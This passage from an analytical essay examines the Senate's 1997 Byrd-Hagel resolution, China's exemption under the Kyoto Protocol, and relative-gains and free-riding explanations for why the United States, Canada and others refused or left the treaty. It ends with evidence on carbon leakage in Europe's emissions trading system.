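| DRI/McGraw-Hill, a forecasting firm | GDP 2 to 3% lower annually | McConnell |
| Argonne National Laboratory, for the Energy Department | Steel output down 30%, with 100,000 jobs lost; 20 to 30% of the basic chemical industry moving abroad over 15 to 30 years, with 200,000 jobs lost; all primary aluminium plants closed by 2010 | Frank Murkowski |
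| Janet Yellen, chair of the President's Council of Economic Advisers | A tax of $100 per ton of carbon needed to return emissions to 1990 levels | Roberts |
| "Preliminary estimates", no source named | 600,000 jobs lost every year | Wendell Ford |
| "Economists", not named | GDP $350 billion lower | Trent Lott |

The forecasts vary widely. Kemp, the Republican vice-presidential candidate in 1996, took the Charles River figures to mean that 250,000 jobs would be lost in total, while Ford, a Kentucky Democrat, expected more than twice that number to be lost every year. Hagel and Kemp also drew very different conclusions from the same firm's work. Taken literally, Hagel's figure of one percentage point of growth lost each year would leave the economy almost 10% smaller after a decade, about three times the loss Kemp reported.

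Hagel blamed the confusion on the Clinton administration, which had promised an economic model for more than a year and abandoned it the week before the debate. He said Yellen had told a House committee that trying to assess the effects of binding limits would be futile. Byrd was milder, saying the administration had not yet chosen the policies whose effects it would have to estimate. He also noted that the worrying Argonne results came from a worst-case scenario.

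Some senators did not expect heavy losses. Ron Wyden said that Oregon had been the first state to put mandatory limits on carbon dioxide and that its economy was thriving. Kerry argued that environmental agreements had generally created jobs, and hoped that American companies would sell clean technology to the world. Murkowski, who supported the resolution, cited an analysis from Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum in which reducing emissions slowly cost a fifth as much as reducing them quickly. He was therefore objecting partly to the timetable, and a later deadline could have addressed that objection.

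All these forecasts concern American losses or the cost of American cuts. No senator quoted an estimate of how much China would gain, although applying Grieco's formula requires one. Some of the lost jobs would not have gone to a rival. For example, if higher energy prices left Americans with less to spend in restaurants, waiters in Ohio would lose work without anyone in China gaining it.

### Would the emissions simply move abroad?

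Hagel also quoted a draft report for the Energy Department on six industries: petroleum refining, chemicals, paper, iron and steel, aluminium and cement. It concluded that limits on these industries would not reduce emissions significantly. They would mainly "redistribute output, employment, and emissions" from countries inside the agreement to countries outside it, which implies a leakage rate close to 100%.

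The forecast covered the industries most likely to leave, since they use a lot of energy and many of their products are easy to ship. Americans' driving and home heating could not move to China, so the leakage rate for the whole economy would probably have been much lower. Senators could not yet check the forecast against experience, because Europe had no carbon market in which to measure leakage.

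Ford went further and said that every ton of emissions cut in the developed countries would be "made up and then some in the developing world". If he meant leakage, he was claiming a rate above 100%, which would mean that the treaty raised global emissions. But his evidence was a forecast that developing countries' emissions would grow quickly, and most of that growth would have happened even without the treaty.

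Suppose rich countries cut 100 tonnes under a treaty and emissions in developing countries then rise by 300. If they would have risen by 300 anyway, the leakage rate is zero and the treaty has kept 100 tonnes out of the atmosphere. If they would otherwise have risen by 280, the treaty has caused 20 tonnes of the increase and the leakage rate is 20%. In both cases Ford could truthfully say that the increase had exceeded the cuts, but he would still be wrong that the cuts had achieved nothing.

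Larry Craig of Idaho used a chart to make a related argument. He said that even if the whole United States became a forest with no emissions, the concentration of greenhouse gases in 2100 would hardly change. His argument was that one country's cuts make little difference by themselves, whether or not leakage occurs, and almost any country could use it as an excuse to free ride.

Byrd made a stronger argument for including developing countries. He said that China's coal use would rise by 111% between 1995 and 2015, compared with 22% for the United States, and that China was about to build a large number of power stations and factories. Building them clean would be much cheaper than refitting them later, so a treaty that postponed China's obligations would make them more expensive to meet. This argument for an early Chinese commitment holds even if no American factories move abroad.

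### China, South Korea and the European "bubble"

Several senators used the language of rivalry. McConnell said the agreement would give "a significant advantage to our competitors" and urged the Senate not to bargain away economic advantages that Americans had worked hard to achieve. Murkowski expected countries without limits to gain "tremendous competitive advantages". Roberts accused the White House of being ready to "unilaterally disarm our economy".

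Remarks like these are compatible with a concern about relative gains, since they are partly about keeping an American lead. But McConnell and Murkowski went on to describe the advantage as American factories, jobs and investment moving abroad. Those losses would hurt the United States even if it did not care how much other countries gained from them.

The countries that senators complained about are better evidence. Hagel, Roberts, Thomas and Mikulski all listed South Korea with China, although South Korea was a military ally whose exemption should hardly have troubled a senator worried about relative gains. Hagel's example of a country where industries might move was Mexico, a neighbour and partner in the North American Free Trade Agreement.

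Some of the sharpest complaints were about Europe, even though most of its governments were American allies and all of them expected to accept binding limits. The European Union wanted to meet its target as a group, an arrangement called the "bubble". Kerry said Belgium might have to cut emissions by 10% by 2010 while Portugal could increase them by 40%. He objected that the Europeans could trade emissions among themselves while the United States was shut out. Byrd agreed that the plan was partly a way to make European countries more competitive. John Chafee of Rhode Island feared it would let Europe "steal a competitive march on the United States", and pointed out that American exports to the European Union were $128 billion a year, more than ten times those to China.

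Chafee measured the danger by the amount of trade at stake, as someone worried about competitiveness would. As a remedy, he and Kerry wanted the United States to have the same right to trade emissions, which would have lowered American costs without taking anything away from Europe.

China still received more attention than any other country. Senators usually pointed to the size of its emissions, which they expected to exceed America's by 2015. None of them argued that China would turn its new industry into military power. When Hagel and Roberts raised national security, they were worried about restrictions on the fuel American forces used. Baucus mentioned regional security as one of many issues between the United States and China, but he thought the two countries' shared interests could help win China's support on climate.

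Byrd's speech fits poorly with a concern for relative gains. "In this particular environmental game there are no winners; the world loses," he said. He wanted each country's limit to depend on its level of development, and said the purpose was "not to choke off Mexico's development or China's development". A senator who wanted to hold China back would have had no reason to offer it an easier target. Some senators may have wanted to hold China back without saying so, but they were willing to criticise China openly.

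### Senators who wanted no treaty

Besides his argument about China, Hagel disputed the science behind the treaty. He said that scientists had "not even come close" to establishing that there was a problem, and cited satellite data showing slight cooling over 18 years. Kerry replied that satellites measured temperatures high in the atmosphere, which fluctuated more than those at the surface, and that the UN's climate panel had found a discernible human influence on the climate. Scientists have since established that Kerry was right.

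Doubt about the science concerns a treaty's benefits rather than its costs. If warming is harmless, cutting emissions brings no benefit, so even a cheap treaty wastes money, and including China only means that more countries waste it. James Inhofe of Oklahoma, one of the sponsors, said he would oppose ratification whatever happened to the resolution. Jon Kyl of Arizona thought the resolution too weak and presumed that many of its supporters would not accept binding limits on the United States under any circumstances.

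Hagel also objected on sovereignty grounds. He asked who would police the treaty and whether an international agency could inspect American companies, or even close them. Kerry answered that the United States already belonged to trade and arms control agreements whose members checked on one another, without having given up its sovereignty. China's participation would not have removed Hagel's objection and might have strengthened it, since an agreement that set binding limits for another 130 countries would need more international inspection.

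Senators at the other end wanted binding limits and voted for the resolution because they thought it would lead to a better treaty. They included Kerry, Chafee, Baucus, Wyden, Patty Murray of Washington and Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut. Murray took a position close to that of the Berlin Mandate's supporters, saying that rich countries had emitted more per person, could better afford the costs and should help poorer countries with money and technology.

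Kerry called the sponsors a "strange hybrid", because some of them wanted no treaty and others considered global warming a serious problem. Byrd admitted that their views differed and asked them to focus on the resolution's operative clauses, where they agreed.

Many senators did share a resentment of the administration for leaving them out. Byrd wanted the Senate to be "in on the takeoff, not just on the landing". Craig complained that American negotiators had changed the country's position early in the morning on the last day at Berlin without consulting Congress. A senator could vote for the resolution to defend the Senate's role in making treaties without having a settled opinion about competitiveness.

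### What "within the same compliance period" meant

The senators also disagreed about what they were asking developing countries to do. Kerry had worried that the words "within the same compliance period" would make agreement impossible. After talking to Byrd's staff, he decided that developing countries would have to start making reductions while the United States was making its own, but that a country without enough money or technology could take two, three, five or more years longer to reach a particular goal. Lieberman thought rich countries could begin first, as long as developing countries promised measurable reductions before the period ended.

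Byrd read the resolution more strictly, as requiring developing countries to accept binding commitments at Kyoto and begin carrying them out in the same period as everyone else. Their first targets could be modest and become tougher later, and no country had to match the United States' target. Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico, who did not want to treat Gambia like South Korea, agreed to support the resolution after Byrd confirmed this.

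Other supporters seemed to want much more. Lott, the Republican leader, said that developing countries would have to "comply with the same regulations at the same time". McConnell spoke of the same emission levels and timetables for every nation. Kyl disliked the resolution's wording because it did not require this, so developing countries could meet the timetable with very lax targets.

Just before the vote, Kerry said nothing in the resolution was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd replied that it was inconsistent and that he had intended it to be. The State Department planned to open negotiations on developing countries' limits after Kyoto, and Byrd said that a promise to negotiate later was "simply unacceptable". Kerry asked for another minute and corrected himself.

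A treaty with a modest but binding limit for China might therefore have won over Byrd, Kerry and Lieberman. It would probably have lost Inhofe and Kyl, and perhaps Hagel, Lott and McConnell. We can't tell from the 95 to 0 vote whether such a treaty would have had 67 supporters, because its likely supporters and opponents both voted for the resolution.

### Why negotiators agreed to Kyoto anyway

At Kyoto, governments set no new limits for developing countries, although they had known the Senate's terms since July. This is puzzling under the political scientist Robert Putnam's 1988 theory of two-level games. A negotiator has to reach agreement with other governments and also win approval at home, so the theory predicts that negotiators will consider only treaties that every country can ratify.

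*Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010) draws on interviews with 26 participants and observers: nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans. The interviewers first asked for each person's own view, then read out three possible explanations and asked for comments.

The first explanation was that other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing. It had considerable support, especially from the Norwegians. One German recalled that most delegations overestimated the president's power and believed he could push the agreement through. Another remembered thinking that parliaments pass resolutions all the time and governments ignore them. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans were using the Senate as an excuse to win concessions. But several interviewees said it was clear at the time that ratification would be difficult. An American pointed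 out that anyone who dismissed a unanimous vote did not understand the American system.

According to the second explanation, the Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one that included it. They might have hoped that the United States would come under pressure to join later. Only the German interviewees gave this explanation notable support, and even they preferred the others. Some of them said they could not have gone home with a much weaker treaty. But most interviewees were sceptical, because the Europeans had made large concessions, including emissions trading, to keep the Americans in. A Norwegian said few people at Kyoto even considered an agreement without the United States.

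The third explanation received the most support, particularly from Germans and Americans. It held that the Clinton administration had already given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that would make it look climate-friendly. Interviewees recalled that the American delegation had held out for a target of no reduction from 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible. Several Americans said the administration made little effort to win senators over afterwards.

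It was also the most controversial explanation. Critics said that Clinton and Gore sincerely wanted to act on climate change and kept looking for a solution the Senate could accept. A former official said the White House had worked hard to obtain commitments from developing countries, and would not submit the treaty without them because the Senate would have "shredded" it. Argentina offered in November 1998 to accept a target, and the United States signed the protocol within 24 hours, but China made no such offer.

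The administration may also have been trying to do both, signing a treaty it could not yet get through the Senate while hoping to persuade China later. The interviews can't settle this, because they took place about ten years after the conference, several of the Americans had worked for Clinton, and none of the interviewees came from a developing country. They are more useful on how foreign governments understood the Senate. Some Europeans took its demand as a bargaining move, which made it a weaker threat than the 95 votes might suggest.

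### Byrd's account of his purpose

Byrd later said that he had wanted to help American negotiators bargain. Hovi and colleagues quote a speech he made in October 2003, during the debate on the *Climate Stewardship Act of 2003* (Congressional Record, 2003), in which he described negotiators pointing to Congress "looking over their shoulders". Putnam's theory allows for this tactic, since a negotiator whose legislature will accept very little can sometimes get better terms, provided the other side believes this and still wants a deal.

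He had already defended the resolution several times in 2001, after President Bush rejected Kyoto. In May, he called it "a dose of reality" about what the Senate would accept, in *The Future Course of the International Climate Change Negotiations* (Byrd, 2001). He criticised China for blocking discussion of developing countries' commitments, but praised its reported progress in slowing the growth of its emissions. He also complained that Bush was throwing out the good with the bad by abandoning the negotiations. A month later, in *Climate Change Strategy and Technology Innovation Act of 2001* (Byrd, 2001), he denied that the resolution had been a "fatal blow" to the protocol. He repeated that developing countries did not have to accept the same limits as the United States, and that he did not want American industries driven overseas.

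Byrd's later account of his motives is close to what he said in 1997. When he introduced the resolution, he told the Senate that he did not want to kill the treaty. In the July debate he added that if it came back with developing countries "off the hook", he would join in "stabbing it in the heart". He consistently wanted a treaty but would vote against one that exempted China.

Later politicians and campaigners used the resolution to suit their own purposes. During the Bush years, Senator Kerry's office described an amendment under which the Senate would find that the resolution was no reason for the United States to abandon its share of the work. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, Ben Lieberman, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* that the words "or thereafter" applied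 the resolution's two conditions to every future climate agreement.

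## Kyoto's exemption of China and the American refusal

At Kyoto in December 1997, the United States agreed to cut its emissions to an average of 7% below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. The European Union agreed to a cut of 8%, and Japan and Canada to cuts of 6%. China, India and the other developing countries took on no targets, so the treaty failed the Senate's first condition. President Clinton asked for less than the Senate did, but he still would not send it the treaty without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries. His administration never defined that phrase precisely. This left it room to bargain with China, but China had little idea what would be enough.

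### From signature to rejection

A developing country that wanted to take on a target had no easy way to do so. Negotiators at Kyoto had drafted an article that would have let developing countries volunteer, but China, India and others objected because they suspected that rich countries would use the first volunteers to pressure the rest. The chairman dropped the article on the last night.

According to Hovi and colleagues, American officials then suggested voluntary, indexed targets to several governments, including China's. Such targets might alarm developing countries less. An indexed target rises with the economy. If a country promises to emit 10% less for each unit of output, and its output then grows by 50%, its emissions can still grow by 35%.

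Argentina took up the idea. After President Carlos Menem's promise in November 1998, just before the United States signed the protocol, his government spent a year working out an indexed target with American advisers. The target was close to what Byrd had asked for, a binding limit that could start out modest. But Argentina produced less than 1% of the world's emissions, and China and India did not follow. The target never took effect, because the protocol made no provision for a developing country with a target.

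Clinton left office without submitting the treaty to the Senate. His negotiators made a last attempt to improve it at The Hague in November 2000, but the talks broke down, largely over how much credit the United States could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests and farmland. More credit would have made the American target cheaper to meet but would not have changed China's exemption. *International Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (Dessai, Lacasta and Vincent, 2003) places the negotiations of these years in the context of national and interest-group politics, and the dispute over forests fits that account well.

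During the 2000 election campaign, George W. Bush opposed Kyoto but promised a law to limit carbon dioxide and three other pollutants. He withdrew the promise about carbon dioxide on 13 March 2001 in a letter to four Republican senators, *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001). In the same letter, he said he opposed Kyoto because it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. He also cited the Senate's 95 to 0 vote as evidence of a clear consensus that the treaty was unfair and ineffective, although some of those senators had hoped for a treaty with binding limits.

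The 80% must refer to population, because developing countries then produced less than half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Only one paragraph of the letter criticizes Kyoto. Most of the rest explains why Bush would not limit carbon dioxide from American power plants. A new Energy Department report had concluded that such limits would shift electricity generation from coal to natural gas and make electricity significantly more expensive. Coal supplied more than half of the country's electricity, and California was already short of power. Bush added that scientists did not yet fully understand the causes of climate change or its solutions.

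None of these reasons depends on China. A power station in Ohio does not compete with one in Guangdong, although factories that buy its electricity may have Chinese competitors. Bush could have sent the same paragraphs about coal and electricity prices even if China had accepted a binding target.

The United States announced on 28 March 2001 that it would not implement the treaty, according to Coon's *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a Heritage Foundation paper. Bush said he opposed the treaty because it would damage the economy and "hurt our workers". In a later statement, *Press Release on Global Climate Change* (2001), he accepted that the United States was the largest emitter and had a responsibility to reduce its emissions, but complained that China, the second largest, was "entirely exempted".

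*The US and us* (India Environment Portal, 2001), an Indian commentary, called Bush's position "frankly no different" from Clinton's. This was nearly right about ratification, since neither president would submit the treaty while China was exempt. But Clinton had kept negotiating for a version he could submit, and Bush ended that effort.

### The case for the exemption

China's government used to answer American complaints by pointing to its continuing poverty, its need to develop and its small part in causing climate change, according to Asia Society's *U.S.-China Climate Relations*. Indian writers put more weight on emissions per person. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, argued in 1991 that everyone has an equal claim on the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions. They also objected to treating methane from a subsistence farmer's rice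 field like exhaust from a rich family's car.

Their centre's magazine, Down To Earth, replied similarly to Bush's letter. *Look who's talking!* (2001) said that the "population centres" he had named contribute insignificantly to the world's emissions because each of their inhabitants emits so little. The average Indian or Chinese person did emit little, but China as a whole already emitted more than any country except the United States.

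The table shows how much the comparison has changed. Its figures are rounded from the Global Carbon Project's estimates and cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

| | US, 1997 | China, 1997 | US, 2024 | China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions, billion tonnes | 5.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 12 |
| Tonnes per person | 21 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| Share of all emissions up to that year | 30% | 7% | 24% | 15% |

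In 1997 the case for easier terms for China was very strong. If China had frozen its emissions, it would have stayed at about 3 tonnes per person, while the United States would still have emitted about 15 tonnes per person after meeting its Kyoto target. The rich countries had also done little to earn trust. In 1992 they had promised to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but American emissions in 2000 were about 14% higher than in 1990.

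But easier terms do not have to mean no limit. A ceiling well above China's 1997 emissions, or an indexed target like Argentina's, would have taken account of China's poverty, its low emissions per person and its small share of past emissions. The best argument against even a generous ceiling is that nobody knew how fast China would grow. Its coal use nearly tripled between 1995 and 2015, far exceeding the forecast Byrd had quoted. A fixed ceiling based on that forecast would have severely constrained China just as hundreds of millions of people were escaping poverty, whereas an indexed target would have adjusted to the faster growth.

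China passed the United States as the largest emitter in 2006, about nine years earlier than senators had expected. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, put China's share of the world's net emissions of warming gases at 23%, against 12% for the United States. The average person in China now emits more than the average person in the European Union, so the argument from emissions per person no longer supports exempting China as it once did. It still supports exempting India, where emissions are about 2 tonnes per person.

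### Did the United States fear China's gains?

Some political scientists have tried to explain failures of cooperation like this one by relative gains. *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains* (Grundig, 2006) compares cooperation on climate change, ozone and trade, and *The Kyoto Agreement and the pursuit of relative gains* (Vezirgiannidou, 2008) examines Kyoto.

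Governments that care about relative gains should sign trade deals more readily than climate agreements, because a trade deal leaves outsiders behind and a climate agreement can put them ahead. On the whole, they have. The Montreal Protocol is harder to explain this way, since countries outside it also benefit from an intact ozone layer. A realist could answer that CFCs mattered little to any country's power, and that the protocol's trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed out.

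Absolute cost could also explain this pattern. Trade agreements usually make their members richer, protecting the ozone layer was cheap, and cutting carbon dioxide looked expensive. The three fields differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot easily show which difference mattered.

American trade policy towards China in the same years is a closer comparison. In September 2000 the Senate voted 83 to 15 to give China permanent normal trade relations, and in December 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization with the Bush administration's support. Senators expected Chinese exporters to benefit. If they had opposed Kyoto because Chinese factories would gain more than American ones, many of them should have opposed permanent trade relations too. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2000 law only ended an annual review of whether to keep American tariffs low and did not lower them,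 and because supporters also hoped that trade would make China freer. Still, it is hard to believe that most senators saw China's industrial growth as a danger in itself and yet voted to make its access to the American market permanent.

The American negotiators' own demands also count against relative gains as an explanation, since a government preoccupied with its rivals' gains would hardly have made them. They insisted on emissions trading, and the obvious seller was Russia, whose emissions had fallen far below their 1990 level when its industry collapsed. American companies would have paid large sums to their country's former enemy to avoid more expensive cuts at home. The negotiators also asked for the Clean Development Mechanism, which lets rich countries pay for projects in developing countries and count the reductions towards their own targets. It would have sent American money to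 China.

Others may have been more worried about such payments. *Neoclassical realism and international climate change politics* (2014) argues that transferring resources between countries can raise concerns about relative gains, so some states prefer to keep theirs at home for future contingencies. This might explain why Hagel opposed emissions trading in any form, but he also doubted the science and disliked international inspection, and either would have been reason enough.

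If the cost estimates that Sunstein cites were even roughly right, the United States would have lost by joining Kyoto, whatever China gained. This is a further difficulty for the relative-gains account, because American leaders may also have worried about China's gains, but we do not need that worry to explain their refusal. To show that it was decisive, we would need evidence that they thought Kyoto was worth joining on its own merits and rejected it anyway, but Bush wrote that it was not worth joining on those terms.

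In a master's thesis, *Are Countries in Environmental Cooperation Concerned About Relative Gains?*, Ike (2016) analysed statements that 15 countries made at the annual climate conferences from 2012 to 2015 and found that every country expressed concern about relative gains. The 15 included Britain, Germany and France, which kept their binding targets, as well as the United States, which never ratified Kyoto, and Canada, which withdrew from it. Because all 15 expressed this concern, it cannot explain why some joined and others refused. Ike did not test whether the concern had any effect, and recommended that others do so.

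Of the United States' allies, Japan had the most reason to fear China's gains, arguably more than the United States itself had, because it is China's neighbour and had long competed with it for influence in Asia. Japan still ratified Kyoto in June 2002, although China was exempt and the United States had stayed out.

### The countries that went ahead

Kyoto could take effect only after at least 55 countries ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36% and Russia 17%, so the treaty could take effect if one of them stayed out, but not if both did.

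One of the Norwegians whom Hovi and colleagues interviewed said that most people had believed an American withdrawal would stop the Kyoto Protocol, and that the European Union's decision to continue came as a big surprise. Free riding is therefore a poor explanation for Bush's rejection of the treaty in March 2001, because a free rider stays out expecting others to carry on, and American officials had little reason to expect that at the time.

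The European Union ratified a few days before Japan. A study of European integration, *The Kyoto Protocol*, found that European countries ratified together and that the Union gave most of the other participants some incentive, such as the prospect of joining it. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

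So the Europeans paid to bring others in, but they did not demand that China accept a limit first. Cost helps explain why. The next table compares the targets with emissions in 2000, using approximate figures from the countries' reports at the time.

| | Target, relative to 1990 | Emissions in 2000, relative to 1990 | Cut needed from the 2000 level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | −8% | −3% | 5% | Ratified in 2002 |
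| Japan | −6% | +8% | 13% | Ratified in 2002 |
| United States | −7% | +14% | 18% | Rejected in 2001 |
| Canada | −6% | +20% | 22% | Ratified in 2002, withdrew in 2011 |

The European Union had the highest target, but it was the easiest to meet because Britain had switched from coal to gas for domestic reasons and many of East Germany's dirtiest factories had closed after reunification. Even so, Schreurs and Tiberghien (2007) judged in *Multi-Level Reinforcement* that the Union had significant work to do to meet its target.

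Japan's target was harder to meet, but in 2001 the other parties allowed it forest credits worth more than half of its 6% cut. They were trying to save the treaty and needed Japan much more after the United States withdrew. The Americans had asked for generous forest credits at The Hague, and the Europeans had refused. If cost had been Bush's only objection, he might have stayed in the negotiations to seek concessions.

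Canada is the hardest case for the view that costs determined which countries refused Kyoto, because Jean Chrétien's Liberal government ratified it in December 2002. Canada needed a larger cut than the United States, in proportion to its emissions, and it sold most of its exports to the United States, which had just rejected the protocol. Canadian companies therefore had more reason than almost any others to fear competitors without emissions limits.

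### Canada's withdrawal

Ratifying put little burden on Canada at first because its governments did not adopt policies strong enough to meet the target. Oil production from Alberta's tar sands was also growing, and by 2009 Canada's emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. It could comply only by buying credits from other countries.

On 12 December 2011, Peter Kent, the environment minister in Stephen Harper's Conservative government, announced that Canada would withdraw from Kyoto. Kent put the price of the credits at C$14 billion, or about C$1,600 for every Canadian family. He said the protocol could not work because it did not cover the two largest emitters, China and the United States.

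Kent's complaint about American emissions is hard to explain as a fear of relative gains. That fear would give Canada reason to complain about China, but hardly to name the United States alongside it, since the United States was Canada's closest ally and main export market. A government worried about costs and lost business would name the United States first, because it was also the main competitor of Canadian industry.

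Free riding better explains the timing of Canada's withdrawal. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. But any party could leave with a year's notice, and Canada's withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the end of the period its target covered. Canada had benefited from a member's reputation for nine years and left before it had to pay. Canadian ministers could reasonably have replied that other countries would not have stopped cutting emissions if Canada had paid, and that the money would have done little for the climate. But every small country can make the same argument, which is why free riding is a problem.

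Canada also refused targets for Kyoto's second period, from 2013 to 2020, as did Japan and Russia. Japan objected that the treaty left out both China and the United States. China's exemption thus became a bigger obstacle as its emissions grew, even for Japan, which had once accepted it. This could reflect greater fear of Chinese competition, but even a country unconcerned about its rivals gains less from a treaty that covers a shrinking share of the world's emissions.

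### Winners and losers inside each country

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that free riding has influenced thinking about climate politics far more than the evidence justifies. They argued that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty restrains free riders. In their view, the important conflict is within each country, between those who would lose from cutting emissions, such as coal companies and miners, and those who would gain.

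Europe's and Japan's decisions seem to support them, since both went ahead after the largest emitter had left. But Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) dispute the argument in *Comment*. They say it attributes two predictions to the theory of collective action: that governments reciprocate one another's policies, and that they do nothing without an agreement to limit free riding.

A small example with invented numbers shows that free riding doesn't have to lead to either. Two states can each make cuts, and each cut costs the state that makes it 5. The first cut is worth 8 to each state, whoever makes it. The second is worth 6, the third 4 and the fourth 2, because earlier cuts prevent the worst damage. A state on its own makes two cuts, since a third would cost it 5 and gain it only 4. If the other state has already made one cut, it makes only one, and if the other has made two, it makes none.

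Three cuts would be best for the two states together, because the third is worth 8 to them combined, so free riding leaves them with one cut too few. But in this example they still act without a treaty, and each has a reason to cut more when the other cuts less, which is the opposite of reciprocity. Europe's decision to go on without the United States is therefore evidence against the idea that governments only act together, but it does not rule out free riding.

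Governments may not behave like the two states. If they did, countries' efforts should be negatively correlated, as the political scientist Justin Melnick points out in a paper that challenges this view. He accepts that earlier cuts by others reduce what a country's own cuts add, and cites Kennard and Schnakenberg for the logic. But he argues that other countries' climate policies also have a second effect. The economic benefits of these policies are uncertain, so countries that adopt them signal optimism about those benefits.

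The same dispute bears on Clinton's decision to make American action depend on China's. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries on how people respond to other governments' pledges. Unconditional pledges increased public support in other countries for ambitious policies, but promises to act if others did had no such effect. This gives some support to the developing countries' view that the rich should go first. It does not show that an unconditional American cut would have persuaded China's leaders in 1998, because they did not have to follow public opinion.

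Changes of government test the domestic account more directly. Australia had a lenient Kyoto target, 8% above its 1990 emissions, but John Howard's conservative government refused to ratify, complaining that the treaty left out developing countries and the United States. When a Labor government under Kevin Rudd took office in December 2007, it ratified at once, although China was still exempt and the United States still had not ratified. In Canada, a Liberal government ratified and a Conservative one withdrew, while China was exempt throughout. Neither case fully isolates the effect of a change of government, because Australia by then expected to come close to its target and Canada was far from meeting its own. But a theory based only on a country's gains and its rivals' gains would not have predicted that Australia would change its policy within days of an election.

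In the United States, those who stood to lose from a climate treaty had unusual power to block it. Hovi and colleagues note that ratification required 67 Senate votes, and that Congress would also have had to pass laws to implement the treaty, which often takes 60 votes in the Senate. Senators from coal, oil, manufacturing and farming states were generally hostile to any price on carbon. One American interviewee thought the administration would have needed to "quiet the losers and create winners" at home, but had no strategy for doing so. Germany also had a large coal industry, but its coal regions had no comparable veto, and its negotiators faced a strong green lobby that expected an ambitious treaty.

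The domestic account does not easily explain the 95 to 0 vote, since many of those senators came from states with little coal and several wanted binding limits. It is also hard to separate from competitiveness fears. A Pennsylvania steelworker who opposes a carbon limit because a Chinese mill would take the orders is a domestic loser, but might accept the limit if China had one too. A Wyoming coal miner whose mine supplies American power stations would lose their job whether or not China joined.

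## Did industry leave? Carbon leakage measured in Europe's carbon market

American senators had only forecasts to support their prediction in 1997 that a climate treaty would drive industry abroad. In 2005 the European Union began charging its power stations and factories for their carbon dioxide emissions, while most of their foreign competitors paid nothing. Economists have been measuring the results since then.

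The charge works through an emissions trading system. Governments issue a limited number of allowances, and each year a company must hand in one for every tonne it has emitted or pay a heavy fine. Companies that run short can buy allowances from those with some to spare. According to *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021), the system covers 14,000 installations in 31 countries and roughly 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions.

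For much of its history, the system was a weak test of the senators' prediction because the carbon price was low. The price of an allowance fell almost to zero in 2007 because governments had issued too many for the first three years and companies could not save them for later. It recovered, then fell again after the financial crisis, and stayed below €10 from 2013 to 2017. It reached about €25 in 2019 and averaged around €80 in 2022 and 2023.

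### How emissions leak

Emissions can leak through trade even if no factory moves, as when a European steel mill's customers switch to a cheaper mill in Turkey.

Emissions can also leak through investment, which takes longer. A company may keep its old furnace in Germany running but build the next one in India. The German plant could operate for another twenty years before it becomes obvious that the company won't replace it.

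Carbon leakage can also happen through fuel prices, without any competition between factories. If Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and people elsewhere can afford to burn more, so leakage can occur even if every factory stays in Europe.

Clean technology, by contrast, can reduce leakage. A carbon price encourages companies to find lower-carbon production methods, which their plants abroad or their foreign competitors may also adopt. If this effect outweighs the others, emissions outside Europe fall and the leakage rate is negative.

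Trade and investment matter most to heavy industry. In *Globalization and the Environment*, Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021) calculated that the world's five dirtiest industries traded about 22% of their output internationally in 2009, compared with 5% for the five cleanest. But the dirtiest industry, which supplies electricity, gas and water, traded only 2%. Power stations have to be fairly near the customers they serve, so a large part of the emissions in Europe's carbon market could not easily move abroad.

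Leakage also makes each tonne cut from global emissions more expensive. Suppose Europe cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes and the leakage rate is 12%. Emissions elsewhere rise by 12 million tonnes, so global emissions fall by 88 million. If the cuts cost €50 a tonne, Europe spends €5 billion, or about €57 for each tonne of the global reduction. The policy is still worthwhile if avoiding a tonne is worth more than that.

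The leakage rate measures the rise in foreign emissions as a share of Europe's cut, so a rate of 12% does not mean that 12% of industry has left. If Europe cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes, 92 million might come from running its factories more cleanly and 8 million from losing orders to foreign factories. If those foreign factories emit one and a half times as much for the same product, they add 12 million tonnes and the leakage rate is 12%. If they emit half as much, they add 4 million tonnes and the rate is 4%, although Europe has lost the same business.

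### What the models forecast

Most estimates of leakage come from ex ante studies, in which economists model the economy with and without a carbon price. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collects 217 such estimates from 25 studies of trading systems around the world. The leakage rates range from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%.

The mean gives a sense of scale, and is well below the roughly 44% at which a state in the earlier ten-state example stopped gaining from the agreement. It is not a forecast for Europe, because it combines national, regional and multinational schemes of very different kinds.

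Chen and colleagues then looked at why the estimates differ so much. The forecast leakage rate was nearly five percentage points lower when a scheme covered an additional 10% of global emissions, because fewer places remain for emissions to move to. Forecasts were also about nine points lower when the modelled policy included protection against leakage, such as a border charge or a subsidy linked to output.

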